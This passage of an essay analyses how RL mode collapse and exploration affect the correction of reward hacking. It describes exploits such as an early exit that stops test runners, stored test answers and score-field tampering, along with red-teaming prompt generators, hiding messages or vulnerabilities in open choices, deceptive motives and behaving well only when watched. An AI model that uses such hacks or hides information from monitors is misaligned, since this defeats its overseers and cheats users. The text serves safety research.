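The fourth premise concerns what happens when the favoured strategy stops paying. Suppose that training on the median task has settled on the visible-tests trick. The developer notices and adds hidden tests, so the trick now earns 0. The early-exit program still passes, because it stops the test runner before any test can fail. This table compares a collapsed policy with a broad one at the moment of the patch, using illustrative probabilities:

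| Strategy | Reward before patch | Reward after patch | Collapsed policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 40% |
| Method B | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 20% |
| Visible tests only | 1 | 0 | over 99.99% | 30% |
| Early exit | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |

Before the patch, both policies pass every time and neither learns anything. After the patch, all eight rollouts fail in almost every group from the collapsed policy. On average, training has to generate about 48,000 rollouts, or 6,000 groups, to get one rollout that passes.

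That first success is equally likely to come from method A or the early exit, at about 48% each, and otherwise comes from method B. The strategy that succeeds gets an advantage of +2.65. With the same step size as before, its odds against the visible-tests trick rise by 30%, and it gains a 14% lead over the other rare strategies, which makes it more likely to produce the next success. The patch can therefore move the policy from one exploit to another, and whether it does depends on probabilities that nobody was monitoring.

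With the broad policy, 94% of groups contain both passes and failures after the patch, so the visible-tests trick starts losing probability immediately. The developer could also have found the early exit sooner, because it appears in 57% of groups of eight and a person reading 50 programs would miss it only about once in 200 attempts. Running the tests in a separate process that the submitted program cannot stop would then reduce the early exit's reward to 0.

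If nobody looks, however, the broad policy keeps the early exit too. The exit's share rises from 10% to about 14% as the visible-tests trick disappears. A broad policy makes the exploit easy to find, but someone still has to recognise it and change the reward.

### Rare in training, common in use

A strategy too rare to appear in training may also seem too rare to matter in deployment, when people use the finished model. Deployment samples from the same kind of distribution as training, so a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100 million will hardly ever affect a given user.

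This is a good reply for most flaws. A program that returns the wrong median once in 100 million requests is more reliable than most software. The reply is weaker for severe harm, because a widely used model may produce far more outputs in use than it did in training. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100 million has a 99% chance of never appearing in a training run of a million rollouts, but would occur about ten times in a billion uses. The strategy that direct penalties reduced to 1 in 260,000 would occur nearly 4,000 times in the same number of uses.

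The probabilities can also change. If one token decides between two strategies, and the rarer choice has a probability of 1 in a million, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes it about 1 in 10,000. A new kind of prompt can have a larger effect. A policy that always copies stored answers from visible tests has to do something else when a user's project has no tests. Its behaviour in training does not limit how likely any particular alternative is in that case.

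Using several strategies on each training prompt is not enough to expose behaviour that appears only on other kinds of prompt. Brown and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves badly only when it believes the year is 2027 or later. They suggest varying the apparent year during training to bring the behaviour out, which requires varied prompts. A policy could use many strategies on prompts dated 2026 without revealing what it does on prompts with later dates.

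### Making absence informative

One proposal is to use a training method that guarantees a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 to every strategy whose average reward is above some threshold. If a strategy then does not appear in 10,000 rollouts, either its average reward is below the threshold or something very unlikely has happened, because a strategy with the minimum probability would be missing from only about one in 22,000 sets of 10,000 rollouts. Without the guarantee, the developer can infer almost nothing about a strategy's reward from its absence, because a collapsed policy could easily produce 10,000 rollouts that never include a strategy earning the maximum reward.

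A strategy's absence from training shows only that it earned little reward on the training prompts. Copying a password into an answer, for example, might earn nothing on training tasks that contain no password but a high reward on other tasks. A developer who never saw the model copy a password in training would be wrong to conclude that it will not do so in use. A strategy can also be absent because a faulty grader undervalues it.

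A reply under the comment objected that the guarantee would hold only with infinite data. Avoiding collapse in the literal sense is easy, since a developer can mix a small uniform distribution over all tokens into the policy, as older Atari agents did with their moves. But training needs a substantial probability of trying good strategies, which is much harder to ensure. The commenter accepted that "avoiding mode collapse" was shorthand for something more complex and hard to state precisely.

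The literal guarantee provides very little. Suppose the software replaces the model's choice with a uniformly random token 1% of the time, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each token then has a probability of at least 1 in 5 million at every position. A strategy that needs just one unusual token, after which the model would continue normally, might appear once in 5 million rollouts. For a particular 100-token program that the model itself would never write, the guaranteed minimum probability is about 1 in 10^670. Even this much randomness would put at least one random token in 63% of 100-token programs, and most random tokens break a program.

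Entropy bonuses are less crude but have a related weakness. *Unexploitable search*, which deals with choices the reward leaves open, predicts that entropy penalties on tokens will work slowly because they also act on irrelevant variation such as variable names. Brown and colleagues add that a model could earn an exploration bonus by writing random strings while keeping the same unwanted behaviour.

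There is also a limit on how many strategies any method can protect. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1,000 strategies can each have a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. If a task has a million distinct ways to earn full reward, at least one must have a probability of 1 in a million or less. The guarantee therefore depends on how the developer groups outputs into strategies. If the groups are too fine, there will be too many for each to have the minimum probability. A developer who groups too coarsely might count method A and the early exit as one strategy because both programs pass, and then never notice that one of them has disappeared.

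A guarantee about the optimal policy may also fail to hold in an actual run, as happened in nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with two equally rewarded numbers. To draw conclusions from a strategy's absence, a developer would need evidence about the policy that training actually produced. One test is to plant a strategy known to earn full reward, give it a modest starting probability and check whether it survives training. Its survival would be evidence for the method, but would not prove that the method protects strategies nobody thought to plant.

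### How certain the low estimate must be

The original comment included the qualification that a strategy should be missing only if its expected reward is low under every plausible hypothesis. This is stricter than requiring a low average reward so far, because a good strategy can do badly on its first few attempts.

After two failures and no successes, a strategy's true success rate could still be as high as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 1%. A method that abandoned strategies after two failures would discard many good ones, so a strategy's absence would reflect bad luck more than low reward.

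Standard policy-gradient algorithms don't track this uncertainty. A commenter on *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* points out that value estimates and advantages only estimate an average. Principled exploration also requires at least a measure of spread. Thompson sampling, for example, chooses each action with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. Other methods raise the value estimates of actions the agent has rarely tried. The commenter regards entropy bonuses and random actions as rough substitutes for such methods.

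These methods were designed for problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly from a manageable list of actions. A language model chooses among a vast number of texts and almost never generates the same long text twice, so the methods would have to estimate uncertainty about strategies rather than individual texts. A person or program would again have to group the texts by strategy.

### Corrections that spread

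The arithmetic so far treats strategies as separate, but in real networks they share parameters. Penalising the visible-tests trick might therefore also make the early exit less likely, even if no rollout ever exits early, because both involve paying attention to the tests instead of the problem. If corrections reliably spread this way, training can correct strategies it never samples.

Even a moderate spread would make a large difference. Suppose the visible-tests trick starts out 100,000 times as likely as method A, and training continues until it is 100 times less likely. The trick's score must then fall by about 16 relative to method A's. If the early exit's score falls by half as much, the early exit becomes about 3,000 times less likely relative to method A, even though it is never sampled. If its score falls by a tenth as much, it becomes only five times less likely. If its score doesn't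 fall at all, the early exit becomes more likely, as the correct methods do, because the trick loses probability.

Brown and colleagues distinguish direct correction from this indirect kind and mainly analyse direct correction, because indirect correction is harder to reason about. They suggest that indirect correction may depend on whether unwanted behaviour in many places comes from one shared objective and strategy. If it does, training against it anywhere could weaken it everywhere. If the model instead has separate habits for separate contexts, a developer could correct one and leave the others intact. The experiments described later test how often each case occurs.

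Correction can also generalise badly. Brown and colleagues warn that when a grader penalises misbehaviour that is clumsy enough to detect, training may make the misbehaviour subtler instead of rarer. On the median task, a check for programs that openly list the three test inputs would penalise those programs but still give full reward to programs that disguise the same stored answers. The policy might learn not to cheat or to cheat less visibly, since the rewards for the sampled programs are consistent with both.

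This objection limits the first premise but doesn't refute it. Training can affect strategies it never samples, but the reward doesn't ensure that the effect is the intended one. A developer can check whether it is by sampling the strategy.

### Breadth also preserves reward hacks

Until the developer corrects the reward, a method that protects every high-reward strategy will also protect reward hacks. The forum post *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* includes the opposite advice, to reduce exploration so that the model is less likely to find unintended behaviour, and credits it to Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety.

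Whether a policy should explore more during training depends on whether the developer can recognise and fix exploits. Suppose an honest program earns a reward of 1 and an undiscovered exploit earns 1.5. A policy that explores widely will probably find the exploit, and training will then favour it. If the developer can't recognise the exploit, less exploration is safer, at least while conditions stay the same. If the developer reviews rollouts and can repair the grader, finding the exploit during training is useful, because a user or a later training run might otherwise find it first.

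Reducing exploration also has a drawback, which is smaller when the known strategies are good. It works best when the model can already do the task acceptably and new strategies would add little. The 2025 comment was about the opposite case, in which developers want the model to perform beyond the level of human examples, so it has to find good strategies for itself.

Each round in which an exploit earns full reward can further reinforce the exploit and whatever disposition produced it. A developer who chooses breadth therefore has reason to inspect rollouts early and often, because waiting until the end would allow training to reinforce the exploit for the whole run.

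### Narrowing before release

Breadth may help in training, but it is a poor property for a deployed model when some of the strategies are harmful. Varying between methods A and B does no damage, but a policy that uses the early exit 10% of the time would cheat one user in ten.

The usual answer is to keep the policy broad while the developer is still learning which strategies are acceptable and to narrow it before release. Reinforcement learning theory has a precise version of this idea, called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration," which the commenter on Turner and Einhorn's post mentions. An agent that meets this condition keeps trying every action in every situation but chooses the action it believes is best more and more often. The commenter notes that agents that explore by acting at random need a separate exploration rate for each situation to meet the condition. Nearly every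 partial text is a new situation for a language model, so its training can follow the general plan of exploring first and committing later but cannot meet the formal condition.

Narrowing can take the form of imitation. *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests training a base model to copy a reward-hacking model using only rollouts in which no hacking occurs. Because this is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, the developer can choose the examples instead of waiting for the policy to produce them. The post says only that this might work.

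The result depends on how well the developer can filter the rollouts. If 10% of them use the early exit and a filter catches 99% of those, about 1 in 900 of the remaining examples still uses it. A model that copied the filtered data exactly would use the exit at the same rate. The filter doesn't remove exploits it fails to recognise, so narrowing can remove only behaviour that someone has already identified. The breadth of the earlier stage makes exploits easier to identify, because one that appears in 10% of rollouts gives people and automatic checks many examples to learn from.

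Once the model has learned to use only method A, a developer can no longer tell from the absence of the early exit whether the grader would reward it. That evidence comes from the broad stage of training, when the model still used a range of methods. The developer would still have to test the narrowed model separately, since the last round of training can change its behaviour on other prompts. A developer who later finds another flaw in the grader would do better to resume training from a saved copy of the broad model than from the released one, which rarely uses other methods.

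## Choices that the reward leaves open

Training can leave harmful behaviour in place even when it appears in every batch of rollouts. If several outputs earn the same reward, something other than the reward determines which one the model writes.

Suppose the task is to write a function that looks up a customer in a database by name. One program sends the name to the database separately from the command. Another pastes the name into the text of the command, so a stranger who types a database command into the name field can read or delete other customers' records. Both programs return the right record for every name in the tests, so both get a reward of 1. More sampling would not help, because the vulnerable program would get the same reward as the safe one every time it was sampled.

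Under the dynamics described earlier, the more common program tends to take over, and if two programs are equally common, chance in the early rollouts can determine which one does. If the model learned to program from old code that pastes names into commands, training could strengthen that habit. A developer who notices can add a test for it, but a long program has far more properties than anyone will test.

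### An even spread over good solutions

*Unexploitable search*, a 2025 forum post by Benjamin Hilton, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, calls these open choices free parameters and considers a model that exploits them on purpose in settings where no single failure is catastrophic. A model with goals its developers did not intend could do every task well while using the open choices to serve those goals, for example by leaving small weaknesses in many programs for later use. It could also hide information in its choices. If 1,024 programs are equally good, picking one can encode 10 bits, so 100 such answers could carry about 125 characters of text to another copy of the model.

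Hilton, Pfau and Irving want a policy that earns close to the best achievable reward but makes its open choices at random. The simplest such policy picks evenly among all the top-scoring outputs. Its choices carry no message, and they serve a hidden goal only as often as chance allows. (A policy that has collapsed onto the vulnerable program carries no message either, but it writes a vulnerability every time, so blocking hidden messages is not enough.)

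Their modest initial target is for the model to produce a bad output no more than half the time. To reach it, they assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar reward, such as the same program with the flaw removed. A 50% rate of vulnerable programs would be terrible for a single user, but it helps if the harm depends on making the same choice many times. If a plan needs a vulnerability in each of 20 programs, and each program independently has a 50% chance of containing one, the plan works about once in a million attempts.

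However, the assumption guarantees one half only if each bad output also has a good neighbour of its own. If there are 99 ways to write a flaw into one clean program, all 99 flawed versions share the same good neighbour, and an even spread over the 100 programs is 99% bad.

### Why an entropy bonus is not enough

Among policies that always earn the maximum reward, the even spread has the highest entropy, so an entropy bonus favors it over the others. A related method, GFlowNets, trains a model to sample each solution with a probability proportional to its reward. Hilton, Pfau and Irving accept that the exact optimum of this method would mitigate the problem. But they expect finding the exact maximum-entropy policy to be intractable in most cases, so the properties of that optimum are not enough to argue that a real model is safe.

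A policy that hasn't reached the optimum can gain entropy without becoming any safer. In the earlier example, a model could collect most of the entropy bonus by shuffling variable names and still write the vulnerable program every time.

They also considered a standard technique from theoretical computer science. A hash function turns any text into a string of k random-looking bits, and a developer could accept only solutions whose bits are all zero. About one solution in 2^k would qualify, which leaves the model little room to choose. Finding one takes about 1,000 tries when k is 10. But a model can vary the whitespace, comments and names in hundreds of lines of code, so k might have to be in the thousands. Even a k of 1,000 would take about 10^301 tries.

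### A game between two players

Their alternative is a game between Alice, the model whose outputs the developer wants to randomise, and an opponent, Bob. For each task, Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil". Alice then writes an answer, and wins if the rule does not label it evil. If it does, Bob wins only if he can write an answer that scores about as well and that the rule does not label evil. This condition stops him from winning by labelling everything evil.

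Suppose four programs earn full reward, and Alice writes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Bob can win 90% of the time by accepting only one of the rarer programs and labeling everything else evil. If Alice spreads her choices evenly, he can win at most 75% of the time. With pass-or-fail rewards and unlimited computing power, the game has one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve alone. In it, Alice picks evenly among the top-scoring outputs, and Bob picks one of them at random to accept.

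Hilton, Pfau and Irving acknowledge that exact entropy maximisation would produce the same policy. They hope to gain an advantage by restricting Bob's rules. Bob could write a short prompt, and an answer would count as evil if the prompt made it less probable under a base model. A prompt about keeping user input separate from database commands should make the safe program more probable and the vulnerable one less probable. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing by shuffling names. Hilton, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with a token-level entropy penalty if sufficiently short prompts can describe every property that matters for safety.

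The game would not protect against a harmful property that has no short description. It could also fail if Alice and Bob shared an unintended goal, because Bob could avoid any rule that would force Alice to change.

The post reports no experiments, but a reply to a comment describes a test that would give the reply's writer confidence in the method. A developer would train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game, and check whether the vulnerability rate returned to normal in a number of steps proportional to the number of imitation examples.

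### Would the game make a harmless model worse?

One commenter argued that the game would reward Alice for sometimes writing vulnerable programs. If she always wrote safe ones, Bob could reverse his rule and label the safe programs evil. In a task with one safe and one vulnerable program, Alice would therefore do best by writing the vulnerable one half the time. The commenter saw no way to adapt the game so that it would almost never favour harm.

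According to the reply, harmless solutions usually far outnumber harmful ones, so an even spread across solutions would be almost entirely harmless. Most of Bob's prompts would concern harmless matters, such as which paper a research proposal should draw on. The reply described it as fairly realistic that the game could prevent mode collapse and stop a model from pursuing the same side goal across many tasks. Keeping the total probability of harmful outputs low would require a much stronger assumption, which the reply described as doubtful for hidden vulnerabilities in code. The game is therefore more promising against a coordinated plan than against individual flaws.

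Another dispute was about whether the rewards are equal in the post's main example, in which a model gives sound research advice but systematically leaves out problems that the researchers have overlooked. A commenter pointed out that a grader comparing two answers would prefer the one that mentioned the problem, if the grader could recognise it. The reply was that the rewards could still tie when nobody can find an explanation that a person would recognise, or when the harm builds up over many steps that each look acceptable. Better graders can give different rewards to some choices that would otherwise tie, but these two situations would remain.

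### A penalty for departing from human behaviour

The commenter who criticised the game preferred a KL penalty towards human imitation. Under this proposal, a person would take over a partly written answer and continue it as effectively and safely as they could. A second model would learn to imitate such continuations, and training would penalise the policy for departing from that model. The penalty would favour the choices a careful person would make. If careful programmers write the vulnerable program 2% of the time and the safe one 98%, the target distribution derived earlier keeps those proportions. An even spread over the two programs would make half of them vulnerable.

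The first response's writer misunderstood the proposal, objecting that such a penalty measures differences in actions and so has the same problems as an entropy bonus, but later corrected this. The commenter did not want to use a base model as the reference, because it might be much less capable than a person or might itself be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The remaining concerns were that the method needs people to keep supplying continuations during training and would struggle to take a model beyond human ability. The reply's writer conceded that the method might be preferable if developers had cheap access to sufficiently capable people.

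Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024), also argue that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. In unfamiliar situations, the imitator is uncertain and gives some probability to actions the person would almost never take, and reinforcement learning can exploit this. Suppose an action raises the reward from 0 to 1, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the person would take it once in a trillion times. With a β of 0.04, a policy that always takes the action incurs a penalty of 0.28 when training compares it with the imitator. If training could compare the policy with the person, the penalty would be 1.1, which is more than the whole reward. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

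### Variety of actions and variety of motives

A perfectly uniform spread over outputs does not determine why the model produces them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploring actions (what the model does) from exploring motives (why it does it and how it perceives itself while doing so). The paper defines motives as high-level features inside the model that influence its behaviour across many situations, and does not claim that models feel desires.

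A policy can vary in its methods but not its motives, or vice versa. A model that uses both methods on the median task might be trying to satisfy the grader every time. A model that always uses method A might be trying to help the user in some rollouts and to satisfy the grader in others.

Riché and colleagues argue that training reinforces the motive behind a successful rollout along with the action. A motive that is never active during training isn't reinforced, so exploration determines which motives the reward can affect. But motives that lead to the same actions earn the same reward. Being nice and being deceptively nice look the same in training and differ only in other circumstances. In a negotiation game, genuine collaboration, flattery and subtle coercion might all close a deal on similar terms, yet lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

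Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, make a similar point about a coding agent. An agent could earn the highest reward because it wants reward, because it wants long-term power and needs a high reward to gain influence after release, or because it has a set of narrow drives that together produce the right actions. Other factors help determine which of these agents training produces. Pretraining makes some motives more likely from the start, and networks may favour motives that take fewer parameters to represent. Many long-term goals would lead an agent to seek power, which makes that kind of agent more likely. But pursuing reward directly takes less reasoning than working out how reward serves a distant goal.

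Sampling more answers to ordinary prompts may not reveal a model's motive, because two systems with different objectives can behave identically on almost all such prompts. *From personas to intentions* (2026) therefore recommends studying the model's internals and creating situations in which different motives lead to different actions. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one such test, in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to remove the tendency. A model seeking influence after release behaves well to avoid detection.

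### Shaping motives instead of blocking actions

Many motives can fit the same reward, and Riché and colleagues see this as an opportunity. If a developer blocks an action that earns a high reward, training pushes the model to get around the block, and deceiving the developer is one way to do that. If the developer instead encourages one of several motives that all allow the same reward, training creates less of this pressure, or none.

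A model might find a reward hack by accident while trying to help in a confusing environment, or by looking for an exploit. The action and the reward are the same in both cases, but training may generalise differently depending on the motive. Developers could try to influence the motive through prompts, by discarding some rollouts, by adjusting internal activations linked to the model's persona, or by giving the model a way to report tasks that reward harmful behaviour. Riché and colleagues caution that limiting activations probably works best for gently steering training among paths that are about equally viable. If the reward strongly favours a path the developer is trying to close, training will probably reach it another way.

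This advantage disappears when the desired motive earns less reward than another. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that when the reward is flawed, the motives developers intend generally don't earn the most. If some tests are wrong, for example, a model that insists on correct programs earns less than one that also satisfies the wrong tests. Encouraging a motive that makes the model refuse an exploit therefore creates the same pressure as blocking the exploit. Encouraging a motive that permits the exploit avoids this pressure, but the model still learns to use the exploit, and developers can only hope that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally.

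Some evidence suggests that context affects what a model learns from the same behaviour. Training on narrow harmful examples can make a model misbehave broadly, but this effect largely disappears when the examples are presented as educational. Training on correct results can also increase reward hacking if the model's written reasoning contains thoughts about exploits. Riché and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because no experiment cleanly separates the effect of exploring motives from that of exploring actions or from related mechanisms.

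Riché and colleagues also have doubts about the theory. Training might teach a model to rationalise, describing its intentions as good while other motives drive its behaviour. Some techniques might change only what the model writes about itself. A model's view of itself might also have little effect on how it generalises compared with its actions in training. The argument assumes that personas learned in pretraining still guide a model after heavy reinforcement learning, which is uncertain. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, which sets out that idea, raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like. Finally, "motives" may be only an interpretation that people impose on patterns of action, though Riché and colleagues think the evidence suggests otherwise.

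### Whether variety is good in itself

In a part of *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that he labels speculation, Turner suggests that less mode collapse may preserve more of a model's "shards", his term for the separate preferences that influence its decisions. Having more shards would increase the chance that some of them involve caring about humans.

Keeping more shards also raises the chance of keeping a harmful one. If each shard independently has a 10% chance of caring about humans, keeping ten shards instead of two raises the chance that at least one does from 19% to 65%. If each shard also has a 10% chance of being hostile, the chance of keeping a hostile one rises by the same amount. A benevolent shard also helps only if it influences the decisions that matter, and variety in a model's outputs does not guarantee variety in its preferences.

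A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that once people know with confidence which action is best, a policy should choose it almost every time. In the commenter's example, a choice between ice cream and a slap in the face, Turner and Einhorn's update rule would permanently leave some probability on the slap. If two options start out equally likely and one is worth one point less, the rule leaves the worse option with a 27% probability. Another commenter imagined a warehouse robot that gets 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. If both actions start out equally likely, the rule would leave the harmful one with a probability of about 1 in 24,000, which is far too high for a robot that shelves thousands of boxes a week.

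Turner replied that he does not regard reward as a statement of what is best. He thinks reward shapes the decision-making inside a model, and that a model can learn to reason correctly without unlimited reinforcement of one line of reasoning. The commenter who wanted near-greedy choices also thought humanity is very far from being able to safely optimise really important things that aggressively. Exploration can also be dangerous, because some actions can't be undone. For example, an agent that breaks its leg to see what happens may not be able to try anything else.

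The case for greedy choice is strong for the warehouse robot, because one action clearly earns less reward. The two database programs earn the same, so reward is no basis for preferring either.

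## What experiments show about missed strategies

A full test of the safety argument would train two copies of a model against the same flawed grader, one with an algorithm that collapses onto a single strategy and the other with an algorithm that keeps several. The experimenters would then fix the flaw and compare how much harmful behaviour each copy still showed, on the training prompts and on unfamiliar ones. The closest experiments each cover only part of this design. Some vary the range of behaviour sampled during training, while others measure what happens to behaviour that was never sampled.

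### Adversarial prompts as training data

The closest test comes from automated red-teaming. One language model, the generator, writes prompts intended to draw harmful answers from another, the target. A classifier scores how harmful the target's answers are, and the generator earns more reward for higher scores. Developers can then use the successful prompts to train the target to refuse.

The generator receives the same reward for the hundredth successful prompt of one kind as for the first, so it can collapse onto a few kinds, just as a policy can on the median task. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) reported that existing generators of this type found only a small number of effective prompts. They added a reward for novelty, and their generator covered a wider range of prompts without becoming less effective. It even drew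 toxic answers from a Llama 2 model trained heavily on human preferences to avoid them.

A repetitive generator leaves gaps in the target's training data. Suppose ten kinds of prompt all succeed, but the generator writes one kind 99.1% of the time and each of the other nine 0.1% of the time. A dataset of 200 of its prompts would, on average, miss about seven of the ten kinds. If the generator wrote all ten equally often, a dataset of the same size would almost certainly include every kind.

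In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming and safety tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether more varied prompts protect the target better. They found that existing generators collapsed or failed to write effective prompts, even when explicitly rewarded for diversity. They built their own generator as a GFlowNet, the reward-proportional method mentioned earlier, and added a second training phase to smooth the result. Targets trained on its prompts were robust to prompts from other generators trained with reinforcement learning.

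This result supports the practical claim behind the safety argument, that broader sampling leads to better correction. It doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the prompts from two generators can differ in other ways, such as how effective each prompt is. The variety is also in the prompts, which are strategies for the generator but situations for the target. The experiment therefore shows the value of training the target in many situations, but not what would happen if the target's own answers collapsed.

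A target model that resists prompts from several generators may still be vulnerable to prompts from another. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) periodically retrained the target on the prompts collected so far, so that kinds of prompt that used to succeed stopped earning reward and the generator had to find other kinds. They measured the cross-attack success rate, which is how often one generator's prompts succeed against a target trained on another's. Compared with GFlowNets, their method raised this rate from 0.07% to 31.28% while using 6% more computation.

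Retraining the target, like patching the grader on the median task, removes the reward for the favoured strategy. A developer who retrains the target repeatedly and saves the prompts from every round can build a broad dataset, even if the generator produces only a narrow range of prompts at any one time. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the final policy and does not preserve the strategies that earlier versions used.

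### Better routes that training never sampled

The generators in these experiments found at least some successes worth repeating. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied models that settled on a poor strategy before trying a better one. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small grid games, for language models. Each game has an observed reward, which training uses, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The prompt showed the grid as text and listed the possible moves, but did not explain the goal.

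Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the games, using GRPO with groups of four. Before training, all the models scored near the floor on every game, without the gap between observed and hidden reward that later appeared. They learned one game, Distributional Shift, well. In the other three, most runs settled on a strategy the designers did not want:

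| Game | Strategy the models settled on | Strategy they missed | Which earns more observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | Entering the water, which ends the episode | Walking to the goal | The goal, by a wide margin |
| Boat Race | Moving back and forth over one arrow tile | Completing laps | Apparently about equal |
| Absent Supervisor | A short cut over a tile that costs points only under supervision | A safe way round | The short cut, when the supervisor is absent |

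Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures mainly to a lack of exploration. The models are competent enough to find a move that earns reward almost immediately, and GRPO reinforces it before they try anything else. Judging from the paper's figures, this explanation seems to fit some of the three games better than others.

Missed strategies explain the results best in Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The smaller models misidentified water as the goal. Each step subtracts a point, so an episode that ended quickly in the water scored better than one spent wandering, and training made the error more common. Reaching the goal adds about 45 points. If one rollout in a group of four had reached it while the other three scored alike, its advantage would have been +1.73, and GRPO would have reinforced it strongly. The reward was therefore adequate, but training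 lacked samples that reached the goal. One 14-billion-parameter run did find the goal and scored close to the maximum, though the result did not hold across random seeds.

In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao also tested a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the game. In 50-step episodes, it averaged 48 points of hidden reward but only 24 of observed reward. They call completing laps the globally optimal policy and list a maximum observed reward of about 50, which they inferred from the original benchmark, but these laps earned about half that. If the training episodes were also 50 steps long, honest laps and the back-and-forth trick earned nearly the same observed reward, so a training method that kept every high-reward strategy would keep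 the trick too.

More exploration alone could not have fixed the failure in Absent Supervisor, because a model that tried both routes would still learn that the short cut earns more reward when nobody is watching. The gap between observed and hidden reward was about 15 points in the two 7-billion-parameter runs that learned the game. It was also about 15 points at 14 billion parameters, though the budget ran out before training had fully converged. When Çağatan and Zhao added a prompt that encouraged exploration, the model tried more routes at first, but it found the short cut and settled on the same policy as without the prompt.

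Several other changes also failed. Giving the model a history of ten steps instead of two made no difference in Absent Supervisor. GiGPO, which compares individual moves made from the same position, did no better than GRPO in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the poor strategies in place, and a coefficient of 0.1 made the models write incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that token-level entropy is poorly suited to exploration that requires a model to commit to a different route for many steps.

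The study directly tests whether training can miss a better strategy, and the results in Island Navigation show that it can. The study doesn't test the proposed remedy, because none of the methods kept a range of complete routes in use. The doubt it raises about exploration as a general fix is justified for Absent Supervisor, where the reward itself has to change.

Qwen3-235B-Instruct, from the same family as the lap-completing model, averaged −9 points of hidden reward in Boat Race when the prompt left out the goal, and 22 when the prompt included an instruction to complete laps. The model could therefore do much better than it did by default, with no change to its parameters.

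### Which reward hacks models find

When the research group EleutherAI tried to get models to learn to cheat, it found a similar gap between what models can do and what they usually do. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has a flawed checker that the exploit can fool, and there is also a secure checker. The difference between the two checkers' scores measures hacking. The exploits range from trivial to difficult for the best open coding models, and every problem description includes hints from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit.

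The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and whether the model received feedback on a first attempt. Hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless the group explicitly prompted the model to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the two checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that growth came from the flawed checkers passing honest attempts that had bugs, rather than from deliberate hacking.

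Every exploit would have satisfied its flawed checker, yet the models rarely used them. A developer who concluded from this that the checkers were sound would have been wrong. The experiment supports that part of the safety argument, but it doesn't show that mode collapse was the cause. The models may have been unlikely to try the exploits from the start, in which case a method that preserved the starting proportions of strategies would not have helped.

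In other training environments, models learned hacks readily. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. They copied text to raise an automatic score, claimed too often that their answers were correct, tampered with a score field they could access, or behaved safely only in situations that resembled a test. In some cases, their ordinary task performance stayed level or improved as the exploit became more common.

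The two studies used different tasks, so they do not establish why one set of models found exploits and the other mostly did not. How likely the models were to try an exploit at the start of training could explain much of the difference, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has tried it.

In the ICML study, student models also learned exploits by imitating a capable teacher. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were more persistent than those learned by imitation, which is another reason to inspect rollouts early. The study shows that models discover loopholes and that some of the resulting habits are hard to remove. It is relevant to the safety argument but doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare a broad policy with a collapsed one.

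### How far a few examples reach

Training on some strategies might also change others that never appear in training. EleutherAI measured this effect by training models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then testing them on 13 other types. When prompted to use exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded with about 35% of the unseen ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

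The same training produced very different habits in two models that could find about the same share of exploits when asked. In most cases, the training made a model more reliable at exploits it could already find on request. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen learned so little hacking from reinforcement learning because its habits changed slowly.

The experiment only indirectly tests the objection that corrections spread, because these models learned to cheat, whereas safety training would teach them not to, and a penalty may spread differently from encouragement. Still, the contrast suggests that developers should not assume that correcting one exploit will correct the rest. They have to measure how far corrections spread in the model in question.

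An earlier paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), examined how easily suppressed behaviour returns. The experimenters trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore full performance without the password. It could also restore other locked abilities, even those behind different passwords. With a grader but no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, but the experimenters warned that elicitation may be unreliable without good demonstrations.

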